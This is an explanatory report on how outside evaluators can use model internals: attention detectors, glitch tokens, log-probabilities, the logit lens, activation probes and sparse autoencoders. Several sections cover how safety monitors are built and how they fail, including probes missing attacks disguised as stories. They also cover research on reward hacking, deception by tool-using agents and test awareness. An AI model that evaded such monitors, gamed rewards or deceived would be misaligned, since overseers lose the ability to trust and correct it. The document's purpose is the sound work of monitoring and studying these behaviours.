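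Chuang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on attention weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict whether a document supported a passage the model had generated from it. For each attention head, they divided the average attention per document token by the sum of that average and the average per newly generated token. If a head spreads 70% of its attention over 700 document tokens and 30% over 100 new ones, the averages are 0.001 and 0.003, and the ratio is 0.25. The model has 1,024 heads, so each generated token gets 1,024 ratios, which the researchers averaged over the passage before giving them to the classifier. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed with human judgement 97% of the time in a check of 70 examples.

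The classifier was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and then the reverse. When the start and end of each unsupported passage were already known, it reached AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.820, respectively. A classifier that used activations from the 28th layer scored 0.836 and 0.847, so neither had a clear advantage. The better text-only detector for each task scored 0.766 and 0.710.

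Errors are not marked in advance during live monitoring, so Chuang and colleagues also cut the text into chunks of eight tokens. The attention classifier's score then fell to about 0.66 on both tasks, and the activation classifier's fell below 0.6. A text-only detector scored 0.649 on question answering, almost as high as the attention classifier. Chuang and colleagues also used the attention classifier to choose among candidate continuations as the model wrote. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, but a text-only detector trained on about 700 times as many examples achieved 59.0%.

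In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) had a small open model (the reader) process a document and another model's finished answer, then trained a classifier on the reader's internals, including its attention. An outside evaluator could use this method because it requires the other model's text but no access to the model itself. With a 4-billion-parameter reader, the classifier outperformed the best of nine language models acting as judges on two of three benchmarks, though by only about 0.02 in F1. Adding attention features to activations or output scores significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reader, and never significantly lowered it.

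Volodichev and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some scores in this field. On one benchmark, a classifier given only the words in the answer, without the document, reached an AUROC of 0.84. It must have learned some difference in wording between the good and bad examples, because it had no information about whether the document supported the answer. The researchers filtered the benchmark before using it.

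Binkowski and colleagues measured how much attention each token receives on average from later tokens in each of the target model's attention heads, then trained a classifier on the few highest averages per head. Across four models and seven datasets, it beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons, usually by about 1%, with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.896. Although the classifier used only attention weights, it relied most on sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention) with unusually large value vectors. Such sinks can strongly affect a head's output, which may be why they were useful, but the researchers describe this only as a correlation. They did not compare their detector with ones that use activations or text, so the result doesn't show whether attention weights are worth requesting.

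Attention-based detectors also do not transfer easily between models. Chuang and colleagues transferred theirs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama to a 13-billion-parameter one, but first had to fit a mapping between the two models' heads. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. On the same unsupported token, the lookback ratios of heads at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04, so a head that signals an error in one model does not signal it in the other.

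Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of a layer's attention heads, and tested it on models it had not seen in training. Its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.515 for Lookback Lens and 0.598 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the generated tokens. The detector also receives those probabilities, and a version without attention reached 0.645, so attention added about 0.05. Such a detector could help monitor new models without fresh training data, but an AUROC below 0.7 is too low for an evaluator to trust any single alarm.

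These detectors are evidence only that attention helps detect unsupported statements, and it often adds little to what the text or other internals already provide. None of them tests for deception, sabotage or dangerous abilities.

### What the embedding table shows about training

The embedding table is little help in explaining a particular answer, but it can show whether the model learned anything about a given token.

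Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different data. A string that was frequent in the tokenizer's data can become a token but hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Such tokens, called "glitch tokens", can make a model invent things or produce garbled text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

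Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out how to find them from the weights. When a token is absent from a training step, the training data do not change its row in the embedding table. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the embedding $e$ of a token that never appears has this length after $t$ steps:

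$$\lVert e_t \rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, \lVert e_0 \rVert$$

If each training step shortens a token's embedding row by one part in 100,000, less than 1% of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. A very short row therefore suggests that the token rarely or never appeared in the training data.

This method fails in models that use one embedding table for both input and output. Training pushes down the score of every wrong token at every step, so even the rows of tokens that never appear keep changing. The rows of tokens that are never the right answer all move in much the same direction, so Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens they knew to be unused and looked for other rows that pointed the same way.

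They then checked whether these signs predicted behaviour. They took the most suspicious 2% of each model's tokens and wrote prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. For most models, this confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary.

The open model OLMo allowed a fuller test because its developers could supply counts of how often each token appeared in training. The embedding measures tracked these counts closely for both common and rare tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 tokens they could test. Of these, 191 failed, including 175 from the suspicious 2%. Tokens in that group were more than 500 times as likely to fail as the others.

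Comparing models supports the explanation that candidate tokens fail because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. GPT-NeoX uses a tokenizer built from the same data as the model, and only 10 of its 993 candidates failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and 175 failed. The model's own training matters too. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but 3,161 of 5,117 candidates failed in the smaller model and 800 in the larger.

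This is one of the clearest cases in which internals predict behaviour. An evaluator with the weights can list likely failures before prompting the model, and random testing would rarely find them. The behaviour is narrow, though. Land and Bartolo mention that attackers might use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards, but they tested only whether a model could repeat a token. The results also depend on how the developer applied weight decay, which outsiders often don't know.

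Evaluators can find some of the tokens a model fails on without access to its weights. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some open models use the same ones. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from those open models and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every model they tested that was older than GPT-4o failed on many of them.

### Reading a rare answer's probability

Someone who can only sample a model has to wait for a rare answer to appear. Someone with its output scores can calculate how likely the answer is. They append the answer to the prompt, run the model once over the whole text, and read off the probability it gave to each token of the answer. The probability of the full answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product:

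$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, its probability is the product, 0.00001, so sampling would produce it about once in 100,000 runs. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because products over long answers become too small to store, which is why evaluators ask for "log-probabilities".

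The calculation assumes that the program draws tokens directly from the model's probabilities. Many services adjust these first, for example by ruling out very unlikely tokens, so the real chance may be zero.

More seriously, the result applies to one exact wording, while evaluators care about meaning. A model could give instructions for making a poison in thousands of ways. If 10,000 wordings each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of getting one of them is 10%. A low probability for one harmful sentence is therefore no evidence that the model is safe. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of the wordings they think of, but the total is only a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. They could instead score a short opening that usually signals compliance, such as "Sure, here is how", but a model can begin that way and still refuse.

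Written reasoning causes a similar problem. When a model reasons before it answers, the chance of an answer $y$ depends on every chain of thought $r$ that could come before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

An evaluator can't list every possible chain of thought, but can sample some, read the probability of the answer after each and take the average. This is more precise than simply counting answers if the answer is still uncertain when the reasoning ends. When the reasoning has already settled the answer, the average is hardly more precise than a count, because each probability will be close to 0 or 1. The average would also miss a dangerous answer that follows only from a rare line of reasoning.

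### Less noise in test results

Output scores work best when the answer has a fixed form, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, the number correct will usually fall between 50 and 70 by chance. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 every time. This removes the noise from sampling and makes a small difference between two versions of a model easier to see, though the 100 questions may still not represent the subject well.

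*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this reduction in variance as a benefit of deeper access. It also notes that output scores can expose details of a model's design.

Output scores can show a model's progress on a task before it succeeds. If the probability of a correct answer rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 between two versions, an evaluator who samples 20 answers from each will most likely see no successes from either, but the scores would show the hundredfold increase. This could give early warning of a dangerous ability, but only for tasks with short, fixed answers, and the most worrying tasks involve long sequences of actions.

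A model can assign a high probability to a false answer. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests, the probabilities of the written tokens were a weak guide to whether a document supported a statement. On ten further combinations of model and dataset, where the models answered from memory, the probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.538, barely better than guessing.

### The logit lens

Output scores normally come from the last layer, but an evaluator who has the activations and the unembedding matrix can compute them at any layer. This method is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream at the final token after a middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the model's last:

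$$z^{(\ell)} = x_n^{\ell}\, W_U$$

As before, this leaves out a rescaling step. It is possible because the stream has the same length at every layer.

In an invented example for the prompt "The capital of France is", the logits after layer 20 might be 4 for "France", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon". Among these three words, softmax gives "France" a probability of 0.71 and "Paris" 0.26. If the remaining layers add −1, 4 and 1, the final logits are 3, 7 and 2, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.98. The lens would show that "France" ranked first after layer 20 and "Paris" overtook it in a later layer. An evaluator could use the same approach to look for cases where a correct answer ranked first in an earlier layer but the model wrote a false one.

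But a middle layer's numbers also serve as input to later layers, and $W_U$ may pick up little or none of the information those layers use. The model may also represent a word differently in the middle of the network than at the end. In either case, the lens can show nonsense at a layer where the model already holds the answer. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers two alternatives. The tuned lens uses a separately learned conversion for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which Davide and Collovà applied to Minerva-7B, accounts for how later layers would transform the stream.

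Even a clear reading does not prove that the model used what the lens shows. Minerva-7B often gave a wrong answer although the lens had ranked the correct word highly.

All of these lenses describe the stream using the model's vocabulary. This works well for a question about capital cities, where the answer is a single token, but less well for many of an evaluator's questions, because no single token means "this is probably a test" or "the user would object if they knew". An evaluator who sees "test" or "fake" among the top words has a hint, but would need another method to find out whether the model represents the whole idea.

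## Classifiers trained on activations

A probe can look for a property that no single word covers, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, because examples define the property. Researchers gather text with and without the property, record the model's activations on both, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart.

### Building a linear probe

Training a probe requires labelled examples. People can label them, but a probe may need thousands, so researchers often use another language model to do it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the training examples and rate how much was at stake in each, then dropped the ambiguous ones.

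The researchers then run the model over every example and save the residual stream at a chosen layer. This gives one list of numbers per token, so they also have to choose a token, often the last, or average over all of them. Call the resulting list $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

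$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the activations are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is −0.5. The total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

Logistic regression finds the weights by reducing a loss, which is −log(p) for an example that has the property and −log(1 − p) for one that doesn't. If the example above is harmless, its loss is 1.31, compared with 0.31 if it were harmful. The fitting program then changes each weight to reduce this loss, in proportion to the activation the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.93 and −1.04, the bias becomes −0.57, and the example's score falls from 0.73 to 0.70. The program repeats this over all the examples until the loss stops falling. A quicker method, which needs no fitting, averages the activations separately for examples with and without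 the property and uses the difference between the two averages as $w$.

Real probes have many more weights. A linear probe on one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 28,672. A classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything, and researchers have to test it on examples held back from training.

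The best layer also has to be found by trial. McKenzie and colleagues settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study at Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave their probe the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of a stored set of attempts to extract information about weapons succeeded against this probe, and more succeeded when it was given fewer layers.

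Finally, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of prompts, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

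*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a prompt about the monitoring task before reading the activations, which requires fewer labelled examples but more computation. Where that takes too much computation, it found that probes did better on the output of sparse autoencoders than on raw activations. Sparse autoencoders break activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

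### From tokens to a whole transcript

A probe can score every token, but an evaluator usually wants one verdict on a whole conversation. Suppose four tokens have totals of −3, −2, 4 and −3 before they are converted to scores. Their mean is −1, which gives a score of 0.27. Their maximum is 4, which gives 0.98. A compromise is to average each pair of neighbouring tokens and take the highest average, which is 1 and gives 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, only the mean would leave the conversation unflagged.

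The right rule for combining token scores depends on how the property is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues got the best results with rules that use every token, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context. A harmful request, however, may take up only a small part of a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues hid such requests among code in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of them, because a few dozen high scores hardly change the mean of a million.

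Taking the maximum solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely, because each extra passage is another chance for one. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless passage in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless transcripts that contain 1,000 passages. One probe that Kramár and colleagues built on maxima missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues reduce false alarms by averaging over 16 tokens in training, so that a single token can't trigger one.

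Labels for whole conversations also cause problems in training. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question before one of them turns to nerve agents. If training applies each conversation's label to all of its tokens, a score of 0.5 minimizes the probe's loss on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss by $e^{z/\tau}$, where $z$ is the token's smoothed total and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens that look harmless then add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty.

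In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) changed the labels instead. They built a probe for the company's model Beam. A language model divided each conversation into chunks and labelled them one by one, leaving a chunk unlabelled if its answers to a series of policy questions didn't all lead to the same verdict. A harmful request and the refusal that follows it can therefore have different labels, so the probe's score should rise during the request and fall when Beam refuses. The probe is also recurrent, which means it carries a summary of earlier tokens forward as it reads. It has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than Beam.

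### Why most alarms can be false

When bad behaviour is rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of one bad answer in 10,000. If a fraction $b$ of actions are bad, and the probe flags a fraction $d$ of bad actions and $f$ of harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If 1 in 10,000 actions is bad, a million actions include 100 bad ones. A probe that detects 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 90 bad actions and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of its alarms would be real.

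For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, an evaluator would need to test about 33,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it can also greatly reduce detection. McKenzie and colleagues cite probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained in 2025 as evidence that activations can reveal deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested the idea on agents that use tools. Its probes used the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts of Gemini agents at work. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It detected 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that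 flagged 1%.

Those false-alarm rates are for single turns, while the detection rates are for whole transcripts. If an honest transcript has ten turns and the errors are independent, a 2% rate per turn means the probe wrongly flags 18% of honest transcripts. The probe for all three kinds of deception in the benchmark (falsification, concealment and equivocation) did worse, detecting 35.9% of cases at the 2% false-alarm rate.

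McKenzie and colleagues found the same limit when detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests to agents with tools. Their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. They concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved it. With more of these examples, it outperformed the best language model that they had prompted but not trained for the task.

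You can usually tell from a conversation's text whether it is high-stakes, so the main benefit of a probe here is that it uses less computation than a model that reads the text. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about a million times less. Deception, cheating and awareness of being tested are more interesting to an evaluator because the text may not reveal them.

### Reward hacking and test awareness

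Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was meant to elicit. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining model internals, reported reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. The count is broad, since Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution. But a probe's alarms are much more likely to be correct when the behaviour is this common. If half of all runs involved reward hacking, the probe from the calculation above would be right in 99% of its alarms.

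Goodfire's researchers wrote two groups of simple code examples, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference. They report that probes for the resulting signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses. If this is also true of other developers' models, it would be a strong argument for access to activations, because the chain of thought is the best evidence most outsiders could hope to get.

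To check what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the passages of internet text that produced it most strongly. One described computers built to do well only on speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in its images to cheat at a task. These passages support Goodfire's reading that the signal is related to cheating. They also show that the signal can respond to text about somebody else's cheating, so a probe might flag an honest agent that is reading a report on fraud. This evidence does not fully support the word "know" in Goodfire's title.

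Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues trained probes on models from four families and concluded in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) that awareness rises with size along a power law. Manek objects in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) that Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one or two sizes in most families, which could hide ups and downs.

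Manek tested 11 models from three families, using 203 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about tests and one about real use. For each layer, the probe was the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of prompt. Manek then scored 400 new items, half from each setting. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with model size, from 0.756 to 0.586. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence against a single law relating score to model size in all families, though all of these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

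Manek also asked each model directly whether an item came from a test. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 77%, and the small Llama with the best probe score got 51%, about the same as guessing. Manek concludes that the internal signal is consistently stronger than what models express. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were scored by AUROC, which requires no threshold, while the models had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". Manek also chose each model's best layer using the test items themselves, and the highest score among several dozen layers will be partly due to luck.

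The probe worked best at a late layer in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and at an early layer in the larger ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly and so make it available at earlier layers. A simpler possible explanation for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen result is that the probe separated the two sets of items because they used different vocabulary. It worked best there at a relative depth of 0.021, which in a 48-layer network is the input to the first layer. The residual stream at that input contains only token embeddings, so averaging a score over them is a way of counting words.

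### Learning the topic instead of the property

Any probe can learn to detect something that correlates with its training labels instead of the property it is meant to detect. If the harmful examples in its training data are about hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe can get a perfect score by detecting computer terms. It will then flag a student who asks how a famous breach happened.

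McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built their dataset. Their first examples relied too much on particular words, so they trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed the examples it classified most easily. Kramár and colleagues added "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a past security incident or review code for flaws. The table shows how several of their classifiers performed on new data.

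| Classifier | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised in a story missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
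| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The simple linear probe flagged 11.4% of harmless security prompts but only about 1% of ordinary ones, so the topic affected its results. It had learned more than the topic, though, or it would have flagged nearly all the security prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text of these prompts, did slightly worse, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe also had trouble with harmless prompts, flagging scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

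Even a probe that detects the right property may pick up information that the model doesn't use, as the truth probe in Minerva-7B seems to have done. Manek has the same reservation about evaluation awareness and says settling it would take experiments that change the activations.

### Weaker results on new data

Probes can also fail when the input changes in form. The attention probe in the table missed 88% of attacks in long prompts after training on short ones, but only 1.3% after training on long ones too. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained only on short prompts had not learned to detect it. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that needed only short ones. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result worked nearly as well as training on long prompts.

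Deliberately disguised attacks were harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, that same design missed 42% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by reading the text. This result is in tension with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. The Gemini attackers only had to write prompts unlike those in the probe's training data, without deliberately manipulating anything inside the model. Training can also change a model so that probes fail to detect what they were built to detect.

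Reflection AI's results are more encouraging. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless transcripts in validation, its probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Beam. The attacks' success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response.

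Some of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 may come from its training on over a million chunks labelled in the same way as the test set. The attackers in the replay had also adapted to Beam but had no chance to adapt to the probe. Still, the probe did far better than the simple probes, which suggests that more data and a memory of earlier text can fix many of their failures.

### Probes as a first filter

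A developer can tolerate many false alarms from a probe if each one only triggers a closer look. In the example with 100 bad actions in a million, suppose a second classifier checks all 10,089 alarms and also has 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags 81 bad actions and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of flagged actions that are actually bad rises from under 1% to about 45%. The second check doesn't help if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

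A probe can complement a classifier that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large.

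Google DeepMind says that this research informed the probes it has deployed in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic's design for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a linear probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the text classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

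Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals a day on a service with a million daily exchanges. Anthropic's announcement describes the month as "deployment", but Cunningham and colleagues call it a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

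Google's and Anthropic's probes are used mainly to detect users who want help with something harmful. OpenAI uses activation classifiers to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, which is closer to what outside evaluators want to predict. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these classifiers run on every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The targets include data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

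OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. The August statement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring activations has become more urgent because written reasoning reveals less than it used to.

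### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, though that figure includes the investigators. The probes themselves need little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small language model that reads the same text. Reflection AI's larger probe, running on one extra graphics processor, reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

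Saving activations takes more storage than scoring them with a probe as the model runs, which leaves only one number per token to keep. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the residual stream at every layer takes up about 3.5 megabytes per token at two bytes per number, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens would fill 350 gigabytes. An evaluator who wants to train a new probe later needs either the saved activations or the model's weights to recompute them.

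Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that copies a model's internals while it serves users, and measured an average slowdown of about 6%. In their tests, copying the residual stream did not change the model's output. The tool could not copy attention weights without further changes to the software, because the fast attention programs that serving systems use don't make them available.

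## Breaking activations into interpretable parts

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has thought of and collected examples of, so probes for deception and test awareness would miss a problem that nobody had anticipated. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to list what an activation represents without choosing the properties in advance.

A feature is a property, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to several features, depending on the context. This makes individual neurons harder to use as interpretable parts, though they are the obvious candidates.

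The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. A list of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could fit in three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. If feature A is present with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a simple nonlinear function can set to zero. If A and B are both present with strength 1, both their readings fall to 0.5. This packing therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

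### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total strength of the features:

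$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4), $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild $x$ exactly by giving the first two features strengths of 3 and 4, with a penalty of 0.7, or by giving the third feature a strength of 5, with a penalty of 0.5. Training favours the single feature, but the model itself may not use that direction as a unit. If "red" and "car" usually appear together in the training text, the autoencoder may learn one feature for red cars.

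Researchers need activations from a large amount of text to train an autoencoder. Once it is trained, they need only the activations from the transcript they want to examine. The autoencoder outputs a list of active features for each token, but the features have no names, so a person or a language model has to read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a label.

Researchers can check a label by using it to predict when the feature will be active in new text. They can also switch the feature off and see whether the model's output changes as expected, which requires access to change activations as well as read them. To check the whole autoencoder, they replace $x$ with $\hat x$ while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when zeros replace the activations, and is 2.4 with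 the rebuilt activations, the autoencoder has recovered 7.6 of the 8 points that zeroing added, or 95%.

Such a score is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved the score. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the team still could not tell how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. Evaluators have particular reason to worry about the missing 5%, because rare behaviour might depend on it.

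Barez and colleagues list other faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Two evaluators who use different seeds could therefore get different lists of features from the same activations.

The results on practical tasks were disappointing. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that a classifier built on interpretable features would generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations. However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation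 monitoring* found that probes did better on autoencoder features than on raw activations.

Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for finding things researchers weren't looking for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping to extract a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. They recommend using sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery and collecting a targeted dataset when the question is already clear. An evaluator could therefore use an autoencoder to form hypotheses and then train a probe to test each one.

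### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. An attribution graph traces how features affect one another on a single prompt.

Researchers first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a feed-forward block's input and predicts the block's output. They then hold the attention weights (and the rescaling between layers) at the values they had on this prompt. This makes the input to any feature $t$ a simple sum over the earlier features $s$:

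$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t} + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of the paths between the two, and the remainder includes everything the transcoders did not capture. In an invented graph for "The capital of France is", a late feature that promotes "Paris" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "France" feature, 3 × 1 = 3 from a "capital city" feature and 1 from the remainder. The researchers repeat this breakdown backwards from the model's answer and drop the weakest links, leaving a diagram that a person can read.

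The graph describes a replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original, which takes white-box access. If switching off the "capital city" feature in the original model doesn't make "Paris" less likely, the graph's link between the two is wrong.

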